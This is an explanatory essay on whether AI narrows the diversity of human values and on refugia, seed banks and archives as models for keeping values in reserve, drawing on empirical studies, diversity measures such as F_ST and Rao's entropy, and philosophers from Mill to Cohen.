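# Refugia and seed banks as models for preserving the diversity of human values

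## The proposal to keep human values in reserve

A value reserve would be a place, community or record that protects some human values from a change that is altering them elsewhere. The idea comes from conservation biology. Biologists and farmers already preserve biological diversity by protecting small areas where a species survives after disappearing from the surrounding land, and by storing dried seed in freezers. A few writers have applied these methods to culture and morality, and the spread of artificial intelligence into writing, advice and everyday decisions has given the comparison a new use.

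### Values, refugia and seed banks

A value is a standard that people use to judge what is good, right or worth doing, and that guides what they do. Honesty, obedience and hospitality are values, but a value need not be admirable. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study that simulated communities of AI agents, gave the agents values through written instructions. The instruction for self-direction was to let independence and freedom of choice guide every decision, even under outside pressure. Other agents received the value of power, meaning control over resources and people, or a loyalty to their own group that left little concern for distant strangers.

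Value diversity covers how many different values people hold, how evenly people are spread across those values, and how far apart the values are, within and between groups. Homogenization is a fall in that diversity as people, texts or groups become more alike.

A refugium (plural refugia) is a place where a population survives after conditions elsewhere have wiped out the rest of the species. The mountain gorilla, which now lives only on certain mountains in central Africa, is a present-day example. The animals in a refugium keep feeding, breeding and dying, so the population can change.

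A seed bank is a store of dried, cold seed samples. According to *Seed Banks* (2024), an introduction for young readers, such banks hold seeds or other material from more than 50,000 plant species, about 12.5% of those known. The most famous is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a tunnel in a frozen mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. It keeps spare copies of samples held by other gene banks (stores of seed and other living plant material). In *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (2025), CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, describes how these copies were used. ICARDA, a CGIAR centre for dryland farming, kept its gene bank at Tel Hadiya in Syria and sent its first boxes to Svalbard in 2008. When war broke out in 2011, the staff packed and shipped what remained. The gene bank was lost in 2015, but ICARDA re-established it in Morocco and Lebanon because the wheat, barley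 and other collections had survived.

Refugia and seed banks are both reserves. Each protects something from a change so that people can return it to use or compare it with what changed.

### Four premises

Someone who worries about AI might want a similar reserve for human values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that people get most of their values from the culture around them. Until recently, a custom or belief could spread only through human beings, which gave some protection, because a culture that badly harmed its members tended to disappear along with them. AI systems can now create and pass on culture too, and a few of them serve a great many people at once. If they favour the same phrases and judgements everywhere, a community could lose a way of judging without deciding to give it up.

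Laid out as an argument, the case for a reserve has four premises:

1. AI is narrowing the range of values that people hold.
2. Some of what people lose in this way would be worth having later.
3. People can hold values out of reach of the change without losing them in the process.
4. People can bring the values they have held back into wider use.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next. The claim that AI narrows values is empirical, and much of the writing about it is still conjecture. *Technohybridism* (2026), for instance, treats the diversity of meanings in a community as a shared resource that people could use up through many decisions to accept an AI's wording, even if each decision is reasonable. It offers the implications as proposals that apply only if this is really happening.

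Even if AI does narrow human values, the loss might be welcome. Few people regret that hardly anyone now thinks a duel is the right answer to an insult. Those who expect the losses to matter usually give one of two reasons. One is that diversity provides robustness. *Culture in the Code* (2026) illustrates this with scientific forestry, in which managers replaced mixed woodland with a single crop of trees. The uniform forest was more vulnerable to disease and storms, and its soil deteriorated without the leaf litter and undergrowth that the managers had thought useless. The other is that new ideas often start among people whom the majority considers odd. For that reason, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a paper about large language models (AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing), argues that homogenization harms minorities first and then everyone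 else. Both arguments support keeping diversity in general, but neither identifies a particular value that somebody will need.

Keeping values in reserve is harder than keeping seeds, because a value exists only as long as somebody judges and acts by it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas denied for a related reason that species conservation is a model for protecting cultures. Keeping a value in reserve is also a disadvantage in ordinary years. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes a small evolutionary model of such a disadvantage, though for the ability to manage without AI rather than for values. In a normal generation, a person who relies on AI has one child and a person who stays independent has 1 − c, where c is the disadvantage of independence. When AI fails, only the independent have children. If c is 0.05 and the two groups start equal in size, then after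 20 generations without a failure there are about 0.36 independent people for every dependent one (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The rarer the failures, the less independence natural selection preserves, and the paper concludes that institutions may have to maintain more of it than individuals would for their own sake. The same could be true of a value that is awkward to live by and seldom needed.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) comes closest to working out a mechanism for bringing diversity back. In its mathematical model, each user has a preference, θ, and the AI starts from an average, μ. Explaining exactly what one wants takes effort, so users settle for results nearer the average, and the next version of the AI trains on those results. As the cycle repeats, a user's loss from relying on the AI rises towards (θ − μ)², the squared distance between the user's preference and the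 average. Doing the task by hand also takes effort, and users stop using the AI when their loss from it outweighs that effort.

If the average is 0 and working by hand counts as a loss of 4, a user at θ = 1 never loses more than about 1 with the AI and keeps using it. A user at θ = 3 faces a loss approaching 9 and stops using the AI once the loss exceeds 4. The work such people do by hand then enters the next round of training, and in the simulations the AI's output recovered much of its diversity within a few rounds. Some users for whom manual work took little effort persistently stayed off the AI, which guaranteed a minimum level of diversity.

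This gives premise 4 only limited support, because users in the model know what they want and notice when the AI fails to supply it. A person whose values had shifted with the AI's output would feel no loss and so would have no reason to leave.

### Stock and yardstick

People who talk about saving values for the future tend to conflate two purposes. One is to keep a stock of values that people can bring back into use, which requires that the values be able to grow again. The other is to provide a standard for measuring how far values elsewhere have changed, which requires that the reserved values stay the same.

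Frozen seeds stay nearly the same for decades and still grow when someone sows them. Because they do both jobs fairly well, it is easy to miss the difference between preserving something unchanged and keeping it able to grow. Even so, their use as a stock depends on people. Food Tank's opinion piece *Who Will Carry Seed Diversity Forward* (2026) argues that a seed may stay alive in a freezer for a century and yet be worth most once someone plants it, tastes the crop and decides to grow it again.

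A record of thought can show that something has been lost without being able to restore it. Yuin Labs' *Epistemic Svalbard* (2026), an anonymous essay written with the AI model Claude, proposes a dated archive of what AI models are willing to write today, in case their makers later narrow that range. The essay is about AI models, so it bears on human values only by analogy. It acknowledges that although such an archive could prove a narrowing had happened, nobody could regrow the earlier model from its old outputs. It also rightly points out that the archive is useful for comparison only if somebody makes it before the change.

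An invented case shows why one reserve may be unable to do both jobs for values. Suppose that a valley community keeps AI out of its schools and homes because its members want to preserve a duty to take in strangers. In 2030 a survey asks people how strongly they feel this duty, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 70 both in the valley and outside it. By 2070 the average outside has dropped to 40. In the valley it has dropped to 55, because children there grew up, met kinds of stranger their grandparents had never met, and worked out afresh what they owed them. An observer who uses the valley as a yardstick finds a gap of 15 points. The outside world has actually moved by 30. In general,

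gap = change outside − change inside,

and the gap measures the change outside only if nothing has changed inside.

The survey forms from 2030 would give the right answer, 70 − 40 = 30, but nobody could learn hospitality from them. The elders might try to hold the valley at 70 by forbidding any new interpretation of the duty. That would give them a better standard for measuring change, but their grandchildren might leave and take the stock with them. The obvious remedy is to keep both a living community and a dated record, using the community to pass on the practice and the record to measure change.

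A stock depends on all four premises, but a yardstick does not require that lost values will be worth having or that people can revive them. It also does not require that AI is narrowing values, since one of its uses is to find out whether that is happening.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Researchers concerned with food security and the loss of biodiversity have already applied the idea of refugia to human memory and practices. In *Bio-Cultural Refugia* (2013), Stephan Barthel, Carole Crumley and Uno Svedin used the term for places where people still carry local memory of how to grow food and look after the species around them. They set out to explain how such places "store, revive and transmit" that memory. In a companion paper, *Biocultural refugia* (2013), they suggested that restoration projects could draw on the practices that survive there as well as on the plants and animals. The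 glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, extends the term to values. Its entry for *biocultural refugia*, adapted from the 2013 work, describes places that shelter once-widespread species and also contain a diversity of "value and belief systems".

The American environmental philosopher Kathleen Dean Moore applied the word "refugia" to ethics. In *Great Tide Rising* (2016), she starts from the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens. Scientists who visited the blast zone expected life to return very slowly from its edges, if at all. They had overlooked small places sheltered by rocks and logs, where moss, ferns and a vole's nest had survived, and much of the recovery spread from these places. Moore tells students who despair over environmental destruction to build "refugia of the imagination", where ideas can find shelter and grow. Her examples are modest ones,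 such as a bicycle cooperative, a seed-sharing group, a sewing lesson and the defence of a marshy ditch behind a shopping mall.

Debra Rienstra, a professor who writes on Christian faith, applied Moore's account to the church. In an essay for the *Reformed Journal* (2019), she asked what would happen if Christians became known as "the people of refugia", meaning people who shelter souls as well as birds and mosses. Her example was the writer Rachel Held Evans, who had just died at 37 and who, in Rienstra's view, had made such places for people about to leave the faith. Rienstra develops the idea in her book *Refugia Faith*. In its introduction, which Fortress Press also published separately as *The Great Work and the Little Work*, she calls human refugia "microcountercultures" and says they are "neither bunkers nor beachheads". People find shelter there for a time and prepare to live differently.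 She uses the image of a tray of seedlings and wants refugia to be permeable. According to a short definition from the book, quoted in Ekstasis' *Necessary Secrecy*, refugia ideally "endure, expand, and connect".

Moore and Rienstra both clearly see shelter as a means to regrowth, so both have a stock in mind. Their work is much less useful as a model for preserving diversity. Moore asks her students to protect whatever is "generous to life", and Rienstra hopes for the healing of the earth and of the church, so each wants to shelter values that she already believes in. A reserve of value diversity would have to hold some values that its founders dislike, and neither of them argues for that. The threats they describe also don't include AI.

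### Schemes for values under AI

Nobody seems to have worked out a scheme for keeping a diversity of human values in reserve from AI. So far the idea appears in essays, forum posts and a few personal projects, some of which are specific enough to examine.

The Human Record is a website that its founder likens to a seed vault. Its *What Is This?* describes a free library of values, parables, proverbs and personal testimonies, started by one person under the acknowledged influence of the teachings of Jesus. It lists 50 of a planned 100 values, seven moral conflicts such as mercy against justice, nine parables and five proverbs. The founder wants people to copy the record, because more mirrors and printouts make it harder to destroy, and also invites AI companies to train their models on it. That may be a reasonable way to influence AI, but it is close to the opposite of keeping something out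 of AI's reach. It would also make the record less useful for testing those models, since a model that had learned the entries could repeat them whatever else it had lost.

Research on creative work has produced more specific advice. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) recommends that organisations have people come up with the initial ideas, let them think in their own languages, and reward originality over speed. But it measured the diversity of creative material from people with different native languages, which is quite different from the diversity of people's moral views.

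The most detailed scheme comes from KH, a user of the online forum LessWrong, in the post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. "Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any kind of thinking a person can. KH asks that anyone who sets off such a process give every living person the lasting option of moving to a separate galaxy, on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. The only AI there would be one that enforces a ban on AI. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the place, and its inhabitants probably could not even see out. KH puts the chance of so good an outcome below 1% and opposes starting the process at all. KH makes the request mainly to get people to think concretely about what a trustworthy AI would have to do, and keep doing, over an immense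 time.

As a reserve, KH's galaxy is an extreme refugium. It protects a way of life, but the values of the people living there could change in any direction. KH accepts that outsiders would do nothing even if the galaxy's people turned to fascism. Because AI might already have influenced a person's choice to move or stay, KH would ideally put the question to the person as he or she was before AGI, which would require some trustworthy record of that earlier self. One reader replied that humanity might split into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much contact with AI each person wanted, and lose its unity.

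The permanent version has no way back, which conflicts with premise 4 and with Rienstra's hope that refugia will connect. KH's variants include a ban that lasts only 100 or 1,000 years, for people who want to stay open to AI after much more thought.

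## Value diversity and whether AI reduces it

Whether AI narrows human values depends on what counts as narrowing. A population might lose some values altogether, keep them all while most people come to favor the same one, or keep them all while its groups grow more alike. Most of the evidence so far concerns the text that AI models and their users write, and only a small part concerns what people value.

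### Measuring diversity

In 2007 Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy, divided diversity into three parts: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly they are spread) and disparity (how different they are from each other). Suppose a researcher asks 100 people which quality matters most in a child, and they answer obedience, independence, faith or curiosity. Variety is four whether 25 people choose each answer or 97 choose obedience and one chooses each of the others, but balance is much lower in the second case. If "respect for elders" replaced curiosity, variety and balance could stay the same while disparity fell, because respect for elders is closer to obedience than curiosity is.

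A measure called Rao's quadratic entropy combines all three. It is the average distance between the answers of two people picked at random:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between answers i and j on a scale from 0 to 1. If every two different answers are 1 apart, four equal groups give Q = 0.75 and the lopsided survey gives about 0.06. If obedience and respect for elders are 0.2 apart and the other distances stay at 1, the four equal groups give 0.65. Somebody has to choose these distances, and people disagree about which differences matter. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* recommends that the people affected settle this before anyone calculates a score.

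Diversity can also lie inside groups or between them, and the two can move in opposite directions. Population geneticists use a statistic called F_ST for the share of all variation that lies between groups. For a value that each person either holds or does not hold,

F_ST = (variance of the group shares) / p(1 − p),

where p is the share of all people who hold it. The denominator is the total variation. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the people hold the value, and it is zero when everyone or nobody does.

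Suppose two groups are the same size, and 20% of people in one and 80% in the other believe they have a duty to take in strangers. The overall share is 50%. Each group differs from it by 0.3, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Some years later, the shares are 40% and 60%. Each group now differs from the overall share by only 0.1, so the variance is 0.01 and F_ST is 0.04.

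The groups have become more alike, while each group has become more mixed. Two people from the same group disagreed about the duty 32% of the time at the start and 48% of the time later. For two people from different groups, the figure fell from 68% to 52%. A national poll would not have shown these changes, because the overall share stayed the same.

F_ST would also be low if nearly everyone had adopted the duty. The last column of the table shows that case.

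| | At the start | After mixing | After near-universal adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares holding the value | 20% and 80% | 40% and 60% | 94% and 98% |
| Variation within groups | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.038 |
| Variation between groups | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Total variation, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| F_ST | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Most people would call the last column a loss of diversity but would hesitate to say the same of the middle one. F_ST is similar in both, so it means little without also knowing the variation within groups. Ordinary exchange between groups lowers F_ST too, so a fall would not by itself point to AI as the cause.

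In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath calculated F_ST for values using the World Values Survey, in which samples of people in many countries answer the same questions. They found that neighbouring countries differed far more in their answers than in their genes. In 2020 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues used the same survey and statistic to estimate how culturally distant countries are from the United States and from China.

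### What AI models write

The best-known evidence that AI models produce too little variety comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They collected real chatbot requests that have many possible good answers, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor, and put 100 of them to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

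When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. A sampling method meant to add variety helped only a little, with 61% of pairs still scoring above 0.8.

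These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they caution that this gives only a sense of scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a stricter comparison from the original study's data, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity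 that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same question.

Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors for time as falling into two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 of the original study's answers and record what each compared time to. By the model's count, 90.2% compared it to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to something to do with weaving, with a long tail of rarer comparisons. In Stirling's terms, this kind of narrowing leaves considerable variety but very poor balance. Time was also one of the least diverse of the twelve subjects on which Schaeffer and colleagues tested a newer set of models, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

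A long tail of rare ideas matters because people can draw on it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the newer models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas barely changed. Each model's own answers became more varied, but the models remained about as close to one another on Rao's measure. Rewording a request can evidently move answers away from the most common idea, but it is much less clear that it brings in ideas the models would not otherwise have produced.

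Neither team could say whether the models are less diverse than people, because neither had a usable set of human answers. Many people would also choose the metaphor of time as a river, which is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot on three requests, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI and discarded them. Settling the question would require answers that people wrote without AI, and these are becoming hard to collect with confidence.

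Survey answers reflect values more directly than metaphors and mottos do. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, describes experiments in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral concerns 1,000 times, with a setting that made its answers more random. The model's answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to the answers of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

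A narrow spread of answers is not surprising, because running one model a thousand times is perhaps more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people. The narrowness would matter if very many people took moral advice from that model. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the cause may not be specific to it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* lists several studies in which models became less diverse during post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and safe. If that is right, part of the narrowing comes from training models to behave well, and developers would have to give up some of that good behavior to undo it.

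Some evidence also suggests that AI models need not reduce diversity. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied using identical data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of its earlier attempts. Codex fitted 359 statistical models and Claude Code fitted 1,058, compared with 342 for 20 randomly chosen human teams. The agents' estimates mostly resembled those of the human teams. However, Codex used the same standard estimation method in 95% of its runs.

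An earlier analysis had linked the human researchers' views on immigration to the results they reported. When Alizadeh and colleagues instructed the agents to adopt an anti-immigration view, the agents changed their methods but reached much the same estimates and conclusions. A blunter instruction to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported from 10% to 90%, but barely changed the estimates. Such an agent might not make opinion more uniform, since its verdict can follow whatever its user asks for, but the diversity of its verdicts would then depend on the diversity of its users.

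### What people write with AI help

What a model writes affects human diversity only if people adopt it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on this. The study recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned them to write with or without AI. Those with AI saw a suggestion from GPT-4o in grey whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, and could accept it by pressing a key. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The tasks follow the psychologist Geert Hofstede's model of culture as an onion, with visible symbols, heroes and rituals in the outer layers and values at the core. The email was meant to bring out participants' values.

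The suggestions saved the American participants more effort than the Indian participants. They also made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, in both content and style. Some of the Indian participants described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the AI is very probably the cause. The study is small, though, with 24 to 36 people in each of its four groups, and each person used the tool in a single study. It shows a fall in the difference between two groups, the kind of change F_ST measures, but not whether the writers felt any differently afterwards. An Indian employee who accepts an American phrase in an email to the boss may feel exactly the same obligation to attend a cousin's wedding.

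Studies reviewed by Sourati and colleagues also suggest that language models make people's writing and ideas more alike. When researchers used the models to polish Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more similar in complexity, and it became harder to tell the writer's politics, personality, gender or age from them. In experiments on creative tasks, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas in more detail, and the less creative writers gained most. But different people's ideas were more alike. Each writer could reasonably be pleased with their own result, since the loss of variety is noticeable only when the results are read together.

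In a preprint of the review with the same title, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) report that variation in style is already declining outside the laboratory, on Reddit and in scientific writing. They don't regard every such decline as harmful, and they acknowledge in the published review that a common style makes coordination easier and can protect people who speak a dialect that others look down on.

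The loss of personal traces also makes values harder to measure, because researchers often infer what people believe from what they write. If AI removes the signs of a writer's politics but leaves the politics intact, researchers who analyze the texts will conclude that people's views have become more alike when only their prose has. Anyone tracking values through text would need to know which texts were written or edited with AI.

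One experiment in the review measured effects on people's opinions as well as on their writing. Participants wrote about social media with an AI assistant designed either to favour or to oppose it. They tended to argue for the position the assistant was designed to favour, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted towards it. An opinion about social media is not yet a value, and most assistants do not have a deliberate slant. The effect would make a population more alike only if many people used assistants that leaned the same way. The WEIRD tilt that researchers found in GPT-3.5 is one reason to think this could happen.

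### What people value

Values did not converge in the decades before chatbots, even though films, television and the internet spread across the world. The best evidence is in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) by Jackson and Medvedev, who analysed World Values Survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They focused on 40 questions that the survey asked every time. For each question, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. For a yes/no question, the square of this standard deviation is the numerator of F_ST.

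Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread in their answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% on prostitution, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. The sample of countries changed over time, but the divergence remained when Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had taken part in each of three decades.

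In their comparison of Australia and Pakistan, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan between each country's first survey and its latest. If we treat the two countries as groups of equal size, F_ST rises from about 0.005 to about 0.11, while total variation falls only from 0.229 to 0.223. This is the reverse of the change in the invented two-group example.

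The survey ends at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so it provides no evidence for or against an effect of AI. Its results do make such an effect much harder to detect, because on the seven most divergent questions the gap between countries grew through the first five rounds and then levelled off. If the next round shows the gap shrinking, AI will be one of several possible causes, and the levelling off started without it. If the gap grows, AI might still have slowed its growth. The survey also suggests that if assistants do nudge people towards the views common in rich Western countries, the first sign would be a shrinking gap on obedience, divorce and sexuality, which some people would welcome.

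*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu, He and colleagues, proposes that AI could narrow human values through a feedback loop. A model learns opinions from people, repeats them to other people in an authoritative tone, and then learns from those people again. The result would be lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

Their mathematical version has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each user takes a new, imprecise measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines all the users' estimates into a new one. Each side weights the other's estimate by trust. The AI's trust in a user is λ₁ and a user's trust in the AI is λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own judgement.

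The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. A user's estimate goes into the AI's answer, and the user then takes that answer as independent confirmation and grows more confident. In the next round the AI learns from the greater confidence. Each trip from the AI to the users and back multiplies the old confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is less than 1, old estimates fade as they circulate and fresh measurements outweigh them. If it is greater than 1, confidence in old estimates grows exponentially, while the evidence from fresh measurements grows only linearly, so errors from the early rounds become permanent. With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 on both sides, the product is 0.81, and only 12% of the old confidence survives after ten trips. With a trust of 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the old confidence grows almost sevenfold over ten trips.

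A small change in trust can therefore determine whether a group is able to correct itself. With millions of users the threshold looks very easy to cross, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight as the group grows. They also doubt that personalised assistants would help, because each user would then have a private echo chamber. For one user and one assistant the product is λ₁λ₂, so it can exceed 1 only if at least one of them trusts the other more than itself. Users in separate echo chambers would at least be stuck with different beliefs.

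The proof concerns beliefs about a fact, and it applies only partly to values. Everyone in the model is looking for the same right answer, so the group ends up in agreement on either side of the threshold, which affects only whether it agrees on the truth. People who disagree about obedience aren't just making errors about a fact. The model in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* fits them better, because its users start with different preferences and can stop using the AI. The double counting does apply to values, since a common moral view could gain authority each time an assistant repeats it, without anyone having found a new reason for it.

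Qiu and colleagues tested the loop on opinions with 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model. The simulated people started with different views on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether a declining population is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an authority that had read and summarized all their views. On each of the four questions, the group's views lost most of their spread and ended near one end of the scale. The same model played the people and the authority, so part of the convergence may come from that model's biases. The simulated people also got no new evidence that might have countered the convergence. Qiu and colleagues want to add such evidence in future work.

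Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. To score diversity, they took random pairs of these concepts and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair had 1,000 concepts. The score mainly measures disparity.

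Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also looked for sudden downturns on the days the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. They found a downturn at each of the three switches they could test, though not on every measure of diversity. For the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of a new version was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, a result this strong would occur by chance 7% of the time if new versions had no effect.

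Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occur. New versions may have attracted different uses. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their values, since a student writing an essay about abortion and a woman deciding whether to have an abortion will use many of the same words.

For values themselves, the evidence for the first premise is therefore a plausible mechanism, some ambiguous logs and an experiment on one opinion. In a 2026 review, Sourati and colleagues write that researchers lack studies that follow people over time to see how relying on AI affects them. They call for such studies to track abstraction, memory and reasoning, but do not mention values. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials on their own users, and that outside researchers give volunteers a browser extension that alters a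 chatbot's answers. Either design could include questions from the World Values Survey at the start and again some years later. The researchers would need to report variation within groups as well as between them, to distinguish groups mixing from everyone becoming more alike.

### Whether AI can also create diversity

Reducing some differences might also make new ones possible. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, agrees that AI compresses human expression towards the average and that people make this worse by accepting its answers without much thought. But he argues that the compression also makes ideas easier to share, because specialists in two fields who describe their work in the same plain terms can understand and borrow from each other. One of his examples is a screenwriter who takes the standard structure of a Western, fills it with science fiction characters, and uses AI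 to blend the dialogue. He predicts a U-shaped curve, in which diversity falls at first and then recovers as people combine things that used to be separate. He compares this with the printing press, which standardized texts and so gave scientists a common foundation.

Ghafouri's argument is a theory with some supporting studies but no new data, and it concerns knowledge and creative work. Something similar could happen with values. If an assistant explains one community's duty of hospitality in terms that another community understands, some people in the second community may adopt it. The two communities would become more alike and each would become more varied internally, as in the example where 20% and 80% became 40% and 60%. People who care about the range of values open to an individual might call that a gain, while those who care about distinct communities would call it a loss.

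The recovery Ghafouri predicts comes only if people treat the AI's output as raw material and keep choosing and rearranging it, and he warns that it may never arrive without deliberate effort. It also requires that the things to be combined still exist, a condition he does not dwell on. The screenwriter can combine a Western with science fiction because both genres survive and somebody remembers how they work. A value that disappeared during the first half of the curve could not be combined with others in the second, so even an optimist about AI has some reason to keep the rarer values alive.

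## Reasons to keep values in reserve, and which to choose

The second premise in the case for a reserve is that some of the values people lose would be worth having later. Showing that values are disappearing does not establish this premise. Eser (2009), in *Ethical perspectives on the preservation of biocultural diversity*, likewise argues that the existence of diverse species and ways of using land does not imply that this diversity is good or that people ought to keep it.

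Eser sorts the reasons for preserving diversity by how strongly they bind people. If diversity is useful, keeping it is prudent. If caring for it is part of a good life, people who do so deserve praise, but others are free not to join in. No one can demand that people preserve diversity unless they owe it to somebody else. She prefers this last reason, justice, because the people who do the damage seldom suffer from it. That is probably true of values as well, since the people who abandon a value may well die before anyone misses it.

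### Values that may turn out to be right

The simplest reason to keep a value that most people have dropped is that they may have been wrong to drop it. Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open its option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a loss is irreversible and people expect to learn more later, it is worth giving up something to delay the decision, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

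For a value, the sum has to include the chance of a mistaken revival. Keeping it is worthwhile if

pB − qH > C.

A value is worth keeping in reserve if pB − qH > C, where p is the chance that later generations rightly take it up again, B is the benefit if they do, q is the chance that they take it up wrongly, H is the harm if they do, and C is the cost of keeping it. Suppose that p is 2%, B is 1,000 and C is 10, in any units. With no risk of a mistaken revival, the left side is 20, so the value is worth keeping. If there is also a 1% chance of a mistaken revival that does 1,500 worth of harm, the left side drops to 5, so the value is not worth keeping.

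Keeping a value in reserve is worth little if later generations can't tell when to revive it, and they will judge it by the standards they hold then. If those standards have changed a lot, the old value may strike them as quaint or repugnant whether or not it was right. So p is likely to be lowest where the loss was greatest.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) only partly supports keeping values in reserve, because Mill wanted people to see the alternatives in use. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a false one makes others remember why they disagree. He extended this argument to conduct, and wanted different "experiments of living" so that people could find out in practice what each way of life was worth.

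Mill's own youth is an example, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that pleasure is the only good. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about, realised that he would not, and sank into a long depression. Wordsworth's poems later helped him out of it, and he came to think that his education had neglected the feelings. He could act on the result of this experiment because a book gave him access to another view of life.

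However, experiments should be able to fail. If a way of life turns out badly, Mill's reasoning favours giving it up, whereas a reserve might keep it going. His experimenters are also adults who choose their way of life, but children born into a protected community have not chosen theirs. Mill cared most about variety among individuals and attacked the "despotism of custom". A reserve of strict communities could preserve differences between groups while leaving very little room for differences within them.

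### Values that exist now

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for conservation that doesn't depend on later usefulness. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argued for a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. (By "value" he means the worth of a thing, rather than a standard people live by.) He thinks a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. The bias isn't absolute, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes the essay, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it.

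Suppose a town with an old custom of taking in travellers builds a good public hostel and the custom dies out. The travellers sleep better than before. On Cohen's view, the townspeople would still have some reason to regret the exchange, and some reason not to have made it.

Critics have mostly attacked the step from particular attachments to a general principle. The blog Philosophy, Etc. (2008) grants that nobody would swap their loved ones for better relationships with strangers, but takes this as a sign that love distorts preferences. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who simply want the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases, because an old thing may have a historical significance that its replacement lacks.

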